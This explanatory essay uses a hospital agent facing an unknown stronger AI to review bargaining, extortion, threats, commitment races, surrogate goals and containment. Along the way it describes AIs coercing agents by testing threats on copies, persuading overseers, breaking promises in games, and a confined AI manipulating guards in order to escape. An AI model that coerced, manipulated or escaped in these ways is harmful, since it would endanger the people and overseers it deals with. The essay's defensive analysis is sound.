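Powell's discussion of a model by Fearon offers some theoretical support for this. In the model, two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. If each small piece shifts the balance of power only slightly, the states never fight, because the rising side makes a series of demands that the other is just willing to accept. The weaker side may still concede a lot. But Powell shows that bargaining can break down if one small piece, such as a mountain pass, makes its owner much stronger.

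Some kinds of access to computer systems give a lot of power all at once. An administrator password may open everything, so the hospital can't hand over just a twentieth of the power it gives. A more capable AI might also combine several minor permissions into something just as powerful, and the agent might not notice until it was too late. An exchange in stages is safer if each step gives the stranger something it can't use to take the next one by force, such as payment or a copy of an error message.

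With *escrow*, a third party holds what each side owes and releases it once both have done their part. The hospital could leave a payment with an escrow service, which would pass it on after the repair had worked for a month. Escrow needs a holder that both sides trust and a test the holder can use to check the work. A capability gap weakens the test, because the stranger could write a repair that works for a month and fails later. The stranger might also be running the escrow service.

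Escrow can also hold a deposit that the stranger loses if it is caught misbehaving. Suppose the stranger could gain 1,000 units by misusing its access, and the hospital has a 50% chance of catching it. The deposit would have to exceed 2,000 units to make misuse unprofitable, and it would have to be larger still if the stranger is good enough at hiding to lower that chance. Some things can't go into escrow at all. For example, once the stranger has copied patient records, no third party can usefully give them back.

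### Outside enforcement

A court can make cheating less profitable. In Salib and Goldstein's sale, if a court always took 3 units from anyone who cheated, a party that cheated an honest partner would end up with 2 units, less than the 3 from keeping the deal. But if the court took the 3 units only half the time, the cheat would end up with 3.5 on average, more than from keeping the deal.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as companies can. Their main aim is human safety. Under current law, AI systems are property, and their owners have good reason to switch off or reprogram any whose goals differ from their own. A capable AI would have reason to resist, and each side could try to disable the other first.

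A contract wouldn't make a stronger party's promise not to attack reliable, since a successful attack might leave nobody to sue. Smaller contracts could help because a court could deal with a breach. For example, people might give an AI computing power in exchange for a medical discovery. Each trade would benefit both sides, so both would have a reason to keep the peace and go on trading.

Salib and Goldstein have less faith in promises that only transfer something from one side to the other, such as a promise not to shut an AI down. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim 0. Humans could exploit the AI but give it 1,500 of the 5,000, and neither side would then gain by changing course. If a lone attacker gets only 3,999, there is too little to split, because the AI needs more than 1,000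 and humans need more than 3,000. Even when a split is possible, humans may later stop giving the AI its share. An unknown AI's promise to leave patient records alone has a similar weakness if the AI could profit from them, because it would give something up each time it kept its word.

The proposal is meant for moderately powerful AI systems. Salib and Goldstein accept that the most capable ones "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no risk in attacking them. They expect trade to last longer than many people think, because even an AI better than humans at everything might pay them to maintain its servers so it could spend its own resources on more valuable work. But they acknowledge that contract rights will do little good if humans run out of useful things to offer. Even before that point, each side might attack because it expected the other to.

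Mohseni replies that laws could still protect people once an AI no longer needs humans, but that someone would have to enforce them against a party that might outwit the enforcer. If the enforcer is another AI, its goals matter just as much. If the enforcement is a constraint inside the stronger AI, it is a form of alignment. Mohseni therefore recommends building commitment devices while humans can still halt the development of more capable systems, because devices built later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

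The hospital's agent can't wait for new laws, so its best chance of enforcing a promise is to find a company or person who is accountable for the unknown AI, verify their identity and let the hospital sign the contract with them. If nobody is accountable for the unknown AI, the agent should treat its promises as unenforceable.

### Contracts between AI agents

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of enforceable contracts. In their game, CT-Bench, two AI players cross a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue tiles. Each player starts with 14 chips of one colour and none of the other, and must use up a matching chip to enter a tile. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left. The players can promise to give up chips for each other's later moves, but don't have to keep those promises.

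The study used 80 boards and six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with each model playing a copy of itself. Without contracts, the players failed to keep 32% of their promises on average. The rate was 1% for Haiku and 94% for the small model Qwen-3-30B, though some players may simply have run out of chips.

In one version, the players could first negotiate a contract that listed which tiles each would pay for. Software then moved the chips automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored 0. With these contracts, both players reached the goal in 79% of games, up from 60%, and their combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

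Half of the boards were asymmetric: the red player could reach the goal alone, but the blue player needed help. On these boards, the contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to spot contracts that would have let the stronger player profit from its position, and settled for balanced ones. A far more capable unknown AI would be less likely to miss contracts that favor it.

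When contracts divided points instead of tiles, only one player received anything from the other on 39% of the asymmetric boards. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the stronger player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when both could see each other's position and chips, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't. This gives the hospital's agent good reason not to reveal how badly the hospital needs the repair.

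The game also produced a small commitment problem. On some boards, one player controlled both tiles next to the goal and no longer needed its partner once its own route was secure. These players then broke 30% of their promises. The rate fell to 21% when contracts could pay them for their partner finishing, so a continuing stake in their partner's success helped a little.

Contracts in ordinary language could leave players worse off than having no contract. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 46% of games with such contracts, compared with 61% without any contract and 79% with coded contracts. A separate model judged which moves the agreement covered, and it made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves. Players did worse because they treated an incomplete agreement as sufficient and stopped making the extra trades they needed.

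In all of these games, the stronger player had a better position but no more ability than its opponent. The players met only once, and the game enforced the coded contracts, which neither player could hack or evade. The results therefore show how much a weak party can gain when enforcement is nearly perfect, but the hospital would have to supply that enforcement itself.

### Programs that read each other's code

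Two programs might cooperate without an enforcer if each could read the other's code before acting. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it will cooperate even in a single round of the sale described above, and neither side can gain by submitting a different program. But the method is fragile, because one extra space in either copy's code would end the cooperation.

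Barasz, Christiano and colleagues found a more flexible method in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Here S is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make S true. Because the system can prove this conditional, it can also prove S. The two programs don't need to be identical, as long as each can reason about the other's code.

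All of this fails if only one side can predict the other from its code. The stranger may be able to run a copy of the hospital's agent, but the agent can't work out what the stranger will do from the stranger's code or weights. An agent that followed FairBot's rule would never find a proof that the stranger will cooperate, so it would refuse every deal. If it cooperated without proof, a self-interested stranger would predict this and cheat, getting 5 and leaving the hospital with 0. The stranger could offer a simple program and promise to follow it, but the agent couldn't verify that the program controls what the stranger does.

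Even if only the stranger can read how the other party will act, the two can still make a deal in which the stranger goes first. Suppose the agent's rule is to release a payment as soon as a repair passes the hospital's tests. A stranger that can read this rule knows it will be paid if the repair passes, so it can safely deliver the repair first, and the agent doesn't have to trust a promise. The hospital still depends on its tests, and it should pay with something harmless, which rules out access to its systems. A stranger that can read the agent can also see which threats would make the agent give in.

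## Threats, extortion and being predictable

If the stranger can run a copy of the hospital's agent, it can try a thousand threats on the copy and send the real agent only one that worked. It then rarely has to carry out a threat, which would leave it worse off. An agent that resists 95 threats in 100 is still easy to coerce if the stranger knows which five succeed. A party that understands how the other learns can also avoid open threats by setting terms under which the weaker side hands over most of the gains just by pursuing its own interest.

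### Extortion without an open threat

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found such terms in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is the sale from the discussion of repeated dealing, played over and over with the same payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for cheating, and 5 and 0 if only one side cheats). The extorter looks only at the last round and cooperates with these probabilities:

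| Last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both cheated | 0 |

Whatever the victim does, the extorter's average score then exceeds 1 by three times as much as the victim's does. Press and Dyson call this multiple the extortion factor. They prove the result by writing a weighted sum of the two scores as a determinant, a number calculated from a square table. The extorter alone controls one column, and the probabilities above make it proportional to another column. This makes the determinant zero, which fixes the relation between the scores.

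A victim that adapts to raise its own score will end up cooperating every time. The extorter then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the victim averages 3 × 7/11 ≈ 1.91 and the extorter 3.73. As the factor rises, the extorter's best score approaches 4.33, but the victim's falls towards 1, where the victim has no reason to cooperate. A longer memory doesn't help the victim, because Press and Dyson prove that for any strategy with a longer memory, some strategy that uses only the last round does at least as well against this extorter.

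A related strategy lets one player set the other's average score anywhere between 1 and 3. That player could reward any habit, and an opponent that adapts would pick it up. A stranger could do something similar to an agent that learns from its results, for example by making each exchange go slightly better when the agent reveals slightly more.

The victim can instead refuse by always cheating. Both sides then score 1 a round, which is 0.91 less for the victim and 2.73 less for the extorter. Refusing makes sense only if the extorter might notice and lower its demand. It achieves nothing against an extorter that has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it.

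### People who refused

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students in Germany play 60 rounds against a computer program without telling them what their opponent was. Some programs used extortionate strategies, including one with an extortion factor of 3. Others used generous strategies, which encouraged cooperation but never scored more than the student on average.

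The extorters earned more than their opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extorters. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extorters and 67.7% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous program. Against the strong extorter, cooperating 10% less cost a student about €0.011 a round and the program €0.029.

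This result depended on the number of rounds and on whether people knew they were facing a computer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying both. When the students knew and played 500 rounds, the extorter averaged 2.94 and the generous program 2.26. The students' cooperation with the extorter rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. In the other three conditions, extortion did no better than generosity. An earlier version of the study, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), reports that in the long games the students themselves scored 1.70 against the extorter and 2.75 against the generous program.

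The hospital's agent is more like the students who gave in. It would probably know it was dealing with a machine, and it could play 500 rounds in an afternoon. Nobody has shown that language models learn to yield in the same way, but an agent that adjusts its behaviour to get better results is the kind of player the theory describes.

Unequal power also favours extortion. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), 13 of 29 players in the stronger position extorted their partners. These extorters earned 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while the other stronger players and their partners both earned 22.1. Resisting extortion was also less effective in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), where extorters received a bonus for outscoring their partners.

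In Press and Dyson's theory, the extorter's strategy is fixed and the victim adapts. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed this. They identified "unbending" strategies against which an extorter earns less the more it demands, including the generous kind that Hilbe and colleagues used. Against their strongly generous program, an extorter with a factor of 3 would average 2.5 and the program 1.5. If the extorter lowered its factor to 1, both would get 3. Until the extorter lowers its factor, the weaker side earns less by being unbending than the 1.91 it would get from full cooperation, but an extorter that wants a higher score has a reason to become fair.

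### When refusing threats pays

The same reasoning applies to open threats. Let *p* be the chance that the agent gives in, *G* what the stranger gains if it does, and *C* what it costs the stranger to carry out a threat that fails. The threat pays only if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a stranger gains 10 when the agent yields and loses 2 when it carries out a threat the agent has refused, it benefits from threatening only if it expects the agent to yield more than one time in six. This assumes that it carries out every threat the agent refuses. It would lose less by bluffing, but refusing a bluff does the hospital no harm.

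Being easy to predict protects an agent that refuses every threat but hurts one that sometimes gives in. Suppose the agent gives in to one threat in 20. If the stranger can't tell which one, it should expect to lose by making threats. If it can find that one by testing a copy of the agent, the chance of the agent yielding rises from 5% to nearly 100%. But if the agent refuses every threat, testing a copy will reveal that too, and the stranger can see in advance that it would lose the 2 units and gain nothing.

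The protection shrinks as the capability gap grows, because a more capable system can usually do the same damage while losing less itself. If the stranger loses 0.1 units by carrying out the threat, it needs only a 1% chance of success. If it loses nothing, any chance is enough, and refusal no longer deters it because even certain refusal leaves it no worse off. Reporting threats can restore some deterrence. If people start looking for the sender whenever the agent receives a threat, and the stranger loses 1 unit on average as a result, it needs a 10% chance of success even when it loses nothing by carrying out the threat.

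A hospital choosing a rule for its agent also has to count the threats that strangers carry out even when the agent refuses to give in. Suppose giving in does the hospital 10 units of harm and a carried-out threat does 100. If the agent always gives in, the hospital suffers 10 units from every stranger that would threaten it. Never giving in leads to less harm overall if fewer than one in ten of those strangers carry out their threats anyway. Refusing does not deter a stranger that enjoys causing damage or profits from it.

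### Threats, warnings and hard bargaining

An agent that refuses threats must be able to recognise them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as an announcement that the speaker will do something harmful unless it gets what it asks for, when it would otherwise have no interest in doing it. "Give me access or I'll flood your booking system" fits this description.

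"Your booking system will crash on Sunday when the clocks change" is a warning, because the crash will happen regardless of what the stranger wants. The hospital would be foolish to ignore it to avoid looking weak. "I won't repair the fault unless you give me access" is hard bargaining. The hospital may dislike the terms, but refusing leaves it in the same position as before the stranger wrote.

To tell these apart, the agent can ask what the stranger would do if it knew no reply was possible. The stranger would drop a threat, since nobody could give in to it. The crash in the warning would still come, and the repair would still not happen. The answer isn't always clear. If the stranger says it will publish a security flaw in 30 days, it may be following the normal practice of researchers who want suppliers to fix their software. If it also offers to keep quiet in return for access, the announcement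 becomes a threat. The agent can still get the flaw fixed, as it would after a warning, and refuse the offer.

### Commitment races

A rule of refusing threats is a commitment, and the unknown AI can make commitments too. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents that choose only by expected consequences will race to commit first, because they make any threat that is likely enough to work and give in to credible threats however those threats arose. The race pushes each agent to commit before it has thought enough, and if both commit at once, they crash like two drivers who have both thrown out their wheels.

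Good intentions don't prevent this. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. Suppose they have 100 units to divide and one of them can use at most 50. Nash's rule gives each 50. A rival rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, gives 33 to the AI with the limit and 67 to the other. If each AI favours the rule that gives it more, and has committed to fight anyone who demands more than that rule allows, their claims add up to 117 and they fight.

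One objection is that people rarely end up in such fights. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code, and that some AIs may be too strong for their victims to retaliate against, but calls these claims weakly held. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a solution. Its author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument and now mainly hopes the method would stop small overlaps between rival demands from escalating.

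The agent has an unexpected advantage in this race because it can't verify the stranger's commitments. A driver who can't see the other car has no reason to react to its missing steering wheel. Likewise, a stranger that can read the agent knows that announcing its commitments will have little effect. This helps only if the stranger would lose something if neither side gave way. The advantage also disappears if the agent believes whatever the stranger says about its resolve.

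For the hospital, the main risk is a rule that is too broad. "Never give in to a threat to patients or records" is fairly safe, because few reasonable requests come with such a threat. But "Punish anyone who offers unfair terms" could start a conflict with an unknown AI that meant no harm.

### Refusing after the threat has arrived

Deterrence sometimes fails, and the agent must then decide whether to follow its rule when giving in would do less harm. Decision theorists disagree about this. Under causal decision theory, an agent compares what each act would cause from now on. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, it considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave one answer or another wherever anyone uses or predicts that procedure. Those predictions include the forecast a blackmailer made before deciding whom to threaten.

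Suppose a blackmailer can cause a loss of $100,000 and asks for $1 to keep quiet. It threatens only people it expects to pay, and it is wrong about one person in a million. People who would refuse lose an average of 10 cents each, compared with about $1 for people who would pay. Refusing is therefore the better policy, even though the rare refuser who receives the demand loses $100,000 to save $1.

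Under functional decision theory, an agent should refuse even then. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls this recommendation "insane", because a person facing blackmail can no longer choose not to face it. Schwarz also objects that the theory requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an answer it doesn't give, and that nobody has explained how to work out probabilities under that supposition. In another of Schwarz's cases, the theory recommends that a man have children although he knows they will make him miserable, because his father may have used the same theory, and if it recommended against having children, the man might not exist. MacAskill also criticizes the theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

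By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, considers functional decision theory correct and its rivals wrong, and thinks adding it would be the most important improvement to Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution does say that Claude need not follow instructions from agents that aren't its principals, and that it can treat such agents with suspicion if they act with ill intent.

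The hospital can mostly avoid this dispute because it writes the agent's rules before any threat arrives. Schwarz agrees that an agent's designer should consider how its character affects the threats it will face. Schwarz would change the agent's preferences rather than its decision theory, for example by giving it enough pride to prefer fighting a blackmailer to paying one. In a later post, Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that ideally rational agents need a way to bind themselves.

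Both sides' reasoning depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts. If it were wrong about one person in a thousand, refusers would lose $100 each on average, and paying the dollar would be the better policy even when chosen before any threat was made. A rule of never giving in therefore works better against a stranger that can predict the agent well than against a careless or clumsy one.

### An agent that cannot concede

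The hospital could also make sure that its agent can't hand anything over. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain strength from having less freedom. If a union's delegate has no authority to accept less than a certain wage, pressing the delegate is pointless, and the employer has to pay that wage or persuade the whole membership to accept less. Shops apply the same principle when they put up signs saying that staff can't open the safe.

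Suppose the scheduling agent could open the patient records itself and would give in to half of the stranger's threats. If the stranger stands to gain 10 and lose 2, threatening the agent is well worthwhile. It is no longer worthwhile if only two staff members acting together can open the records and they would give in 2% of the time. An agent that must ask its principals before granting access already has this protection, though the hospital may have introduced the rule for other reasons.

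The limit has to be real. A stranger has little reason to believe an agent that merely says it lacks authority, and a stranger that can test the hospital's systems will find out if the claim is false. The stranger also has to learn of the limit before it makes the threat, since a robber who hasn't seen the sign may shoot the cashier anyway. The hospital should therefore state the limit in the agent's first message.

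Limiting the agent's authority also shifts the pressure to the people who have that authority. They may be easier to frighten than the agent, and AI is already good at persuading people. If the agent passes on the stranger's messages word for word, it gives the stranger a direct way to frighten or persuade them. It would do better to report, in its own words, what the stranger demands and says it will do. Limited authority also means that the hospital loses any good offer that expires before someone with authority reads it.

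### Vast promises and threats

A stranger that can't make a credible threat might try to compensate by making an enormous one. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to come back the next day and use magical powers to give Pascal an astronomical number of happy days. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger can always promise enough to outweigh his doubt. In Yudkowsky's earlier version, the mugger threatens to kill an unimaginable number of simulated people.

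The stranger claims it will kill a quadrillion people unless the agent hands over the hospital's records. If the agent gives this claim a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, the expected loss from refusing is a million lives, and an agent that maximises expected value should comply. If the agent lowers its estimate, the stranger can threaten more people. The problem is worse with a far more capable AI than with a mugger, because the agent can't be sure what the AI can do.

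Philosophers have proposed several solutions. One is to cap how much any outcome can count, whether good or bad. With a cap of 1,000 units, a one-in-a-billion chance of any outcome counts for at most a millionth of a unit. But any cap implies that beyond some point extra deaths hardly matter, which many people find hard to accept.

Another approach is to lower the probability as the claim grows. Very few people can ever decide the fate of a quadrillion others, so the agent should start by giving itself at most about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being one of them. The expected loss is then no more than about one life, however many lives the stranger threatens. But strong evidence of a real catastrophe would have to overcome the same tiny starting probability.

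A simpler rule is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. But the threshold is arbitrary, and someone could divide a serious risk into many small ones that each fall below it. One could also argue that the stranger is as likely to cause the disaster if the agent obeys as if it refuses, so the two chances cancel. But they are unlikely to cancel exactly, and a tiny difference multiplied by a quadrillion is still large.

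The hospital's agent doesn't need to choose among these. An agent that obeys anyone who claims the stakes are high enough will attract more such claims, so the case for refusing threats applies here too. Its principals also never asked it to trade their records against the fate of a quadrillion strangers. It can pass the claim on to them, which takes little effort and leaves the decision with people who can look for evidence.

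### Surrogate goals

Refusal prevents some threats but makes the rest more destructive, since the stranger may carry them out. A *surrogate goal* is an attempt to limit that damage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann gave it its name the following year. In the hospital's case it would work like this:

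1. The stranger could threaten to spend $100 of computing power on flooding the booking system unless it gets access.
2. Before any threat arrives, the hospital gives its agent an extra goal: to prevent the stranger from wasting $100 of computing power on pointless sums. The agent gives this exactly as much weight as preventing the attack.
3. The stranger can now threaten to do the pointless sums. This costs it the same as the attack, and the agent is just as likely to give in.
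4. If the agent refuses and the stranger carries out the threat, the stranger has wasted its own computing power and no patient misses an appointment.

Suppose the agent gives in 30% of the time, and each time it does, the hospital loses 10 and the stranger gains 10. The stranger loses 2 if it carries out either threat, and the hospital would lose 100 in the attack. The stranger expects to gain 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 from either threat. The hospital expects to lose 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 73 from the real threat and 3 from the surrogate one.

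This is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) defines this as a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party better off whatever their original strategies were. Here, the stranger is no worse off and the hospital is much better off. They don't have to agree on what is fair, and the hospital doesn't have to work out who would win a conflict.

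The stranger does equally well with either threat, so it might still choose the real one. The hospital could have its agent give in to real threats slightly less often, say 25% of the time. The stranger would then expect 1.0 from the real threat and 1.6 from the surrogate. But a stranger that doesn't know about the surrogate goal would then carry out real threats more often.

The stranger must also believe that the agent has the goal. Being able to run copies of the agent helps, since the stranger can check how a copy responds. But a hostile stranger that wants to harm patients has no use for a harmless substitute. DiGiovanni warns that AIs might also lock in commitments that rule out such arrangements, and describes plans to test models for this in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026). Finding a suitable arrangement can also be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises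 Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) shows that deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings.

### Building surrogate goals into language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can have such goals. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with three versions of a threat. In the real version of one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing or it will spend money spreading damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. In the third version, the threat is pointless, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The aim was for a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had to the real one, and to ignore the pointless one.

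The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning (further training) on examples of the desired responses. The third split the task into three separate conversations. The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the corresponding real one, and finally responded to the rewritten version. In the last conversation, the model couldn't see that the original threat was harmless, so that couldn't affect its answer. The fourth was the same, but with a fine-tuned model doing the rewriting.

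Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, the three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by more than 10 points when the models answered without reasoning first.

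In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions to get the models to vary their responses sensibly. An agent that gave in to both kinds of threat alike would hand something over to anyone who phrased a request as a threat.

The experiment used old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which could only give in or refuse. An agent in a real encounter could also call the police or repair the damage, and it is unclear what the matching response to a surrogate threat would be. The experiment shows that developers can make a model respond as if it had a surrogate goal. But it had no threatener that could choose between the two threats, so it leaves open whether a more capable AI would switch to the surrogate threat.

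### One weakness in every copy

Other agents built on the same model will probably respond to threats the same way the hospital's agent does. Anthropic found this conformity in several experiments besides the one with identical branch names. Agents asked to write short fiction on any subject repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk to each other, the agents all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

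A stranger has more to gain from finding a threat that works when many agents run the same model. Suppose it takes 500 units of effort to find a message that makes an agent give in, and each success gains the stranger 10 units. The search isn't worthwhile for one hospital, but if 1,000 hospitals use the same model and the message works on all of them, the stranger gains 10,000. If the agents gave in to different threats, the stranger would have to search again for each one.

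Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and come from different companies, but still less than people do. A hospital can add variety by giving its agent private instructions, but these may not remove a weakness that comes from the model's training. Having a second copy of the agent check the first one's decision helps little, because it had the same training, so the hospital should use a person or a different model instead.

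Uniformity also makes a single concession more dangerous, because the stranger learns from it that the other copies will probably give in too. Other hospitals may then receive the same threat within minutes. Access limits enforced by the hospital's software don't depend on the model, so they will hold even against a message that works on every copy.

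## Containment: closing channels and the use of force

An agent that can't trust the stranger or bargain safely with it can stop dealing with it. The hospital's agent would send no reply, run nothing the stranger supplies and pass none of its messages to other agents. These rules limit the agent's own exposure, and it can follow them without having any power over the stranger. Restraining the stranger, for example by attacking the computers it runs on, is much harder and does real damage if the agent has misjudged it.

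### Limiting exposure

Each rule closes a different route. Code that the agent runs can use all of the agent's permissions, so a harmful repair could reach the rotas without the stranger ever getting a password. If the agent forwards a message, the next agent receives it from a colleague and may be less wary of it. A reply shows the stranger how the agent responded to its argument and gives the stranger a chance to try another.

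Repeated attempts can make persuasion much more effective. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), various models tried to change a small model's position on a seven-point scale, and the larger ones generally did better. With a single message, the average gain ranged from almost nothing to 0.23. With three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 averaged a gain of 1.27. These models are old and the target was tiny, but the experiment is a reason to end a conversation early.

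Smith and colleagues also tested agents that asked an overseer to approve requests it had good grounds to reject. The persuading agents could keep arguing after a refusal, while the comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision. Part of the persuading agents' success therefore came from having more chances to get approval. An agent can remove those extra chances by refusing once and reading no further messages.

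### When reading is a risk

Silence doesn't protect an agent from a message it has already read. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that weaker models were easier to persuade, while the persuader's ability mattered less. Reasoning before answering helped somewhat, reducing the rate at which models gave up correct answers under persuasion by 3.4 percentage points in one set of tests and 10.4 in another.

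The effects of persuasion can also last. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) describes a test of whether models kept a new opinion through eight unrelated exchanges. Persuasion made lasting changes more common in GPT and Mistral models, especially when the message cited an authority or evidence. A Llama model changed its stance so often without persuasion that the tactics had no added effect.

Suspicion of the sender is also not enough. The overseers that Smith and colleagues tested usually recognised and disregarded threats, but false claims often influenced them. A far more capable AI could presumably choose claims that the agent cannot check.

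Unlike a person, an agent can start again from a state saved before it read the message. The hospital should then leave it a short note that records the contact but omits the stranger's words. Without the note, the stranger could try a different message on an agent that had forgotten the first.

### Messages from other civilisations

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence have a similar problem, because the sender of a message may be far more advanced than its readers. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, asked whether such a message could be made safe. People can print a simple picture and study it on paper, so only its meaning could do harm. A long technical message needs a computer, and reading it may involve running code it contains. Even TeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use, can express any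 program, and a compressed message needs instructions for unpacking it, which a computer must run.

Hippke and Learned imagine a message that contains an AI offering to answer questions. A careful government runs the AI on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. Accepting would start a trade with no clear limit, even though the offer seems reasonable. The AI might also approach a guard whose daughter is dying, or win public support for its release once news of it leaks. They conclude that the AI will eventually get out, because it has some chance of escaping in any period.

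That conclusion holds only if the chance of escape doesn't shrink too fast. A 1% chance every year adds up to about 63% over a century, but if the chance started at 1% and halved each year, the total would never reach 2%. Another part of their argument is harder to answer. People would run the AI only to learn something from it, and any channel that carries useful answers can also carry persuasion. One proposal is to let a confined AI answer only yes or no, which makes it less able to persuade but also less useful.

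Avoiding all risk would require destroying a complex message unread. Hippke and Learned still "strongly encourage" reading it, because they believe the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. Weighing risk against benefit in the same way leads to the opposite conclusion for the hospital, which puts the chance of hostility at 5% and would gain only a repaired booking system.

A language model also has no inert medium, like paper, on which to read a message. The text it reads directly shapes what it does next, so even a message in plain words can act a little like code.

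*SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) presents draft rules for astronomers who detect a signal. The discoverers should seek independent observations from more than one organisation, report a confirmed discovery openly, and not reply until international consultations have considered whether to. The clause on replies was contentious, and its wording changed between drafts. The scheduling agent could likewise stay silent until its principals decide. But it needs its rule in advance, because the unknown AI can write again in a second, whereas a signal from another star takes years to arrive.

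Under the draft, scientists should also preserve the data and share it widely. Hippke and Learned point out that nobody can contain a message once many people have it. The hospital can keep the evidence without spreading it by storing the stranger's messages where staff can examine them but other agents won't read them while working.

In Scientific American's *How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe*, the astrophysicist Avi Loeb recommends watching what an alien probe looks for, and then how it responds to people, before trying to engage it. First impressions can mislead, as the Trojan horse did. Loeb adds that people may need their own AI to interpret an alien one. A weaker AI would then be reading a stronger one's messages, as the hospital's agent already does.

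### Imagining a stronger mind

Arbital's advice extends this caution to an AI's own thoughts. It recommends designing early advanced AI so that it doesn't model distant superintelligences at all. A detailed enough model of a hostile mind would be a hostile mind running inside the AI, and it might find a way to take control. The AI might also work out what such a mind would threaten and give in without receiving any threat.

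Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was not worried by this and thought raising such strange concerns could lead people to dismiss AI safety. Yudkowsky replied that the danger arises when a very capable AI deliberately uses only part of its ability, because a mind it simulates might not hold back.

The scheduling agent is far too weak to model the stranger in that much detail. But if it writes out the stranger's best arguments, it could still be persuaded by them, because a language model reads its own output. It can refuse access without making the case for granting it.

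### What silence is worth to the hospital

With the payoffs in the hospital's table, the expected value of containing the stranger without reporting it is

0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.05 × (−20) = −1

Silence scored better than negotiating limited access (−5.05) or deferring (−45.5). If the ratio of helpful to trading strangers stays the same, silence beats negotiating whenever the chance of hostility is above about 2.8%. Offering access only to a test copy scored 0.8, slightly better than silence, but it requires limits that hold and an agent that keeps talking.

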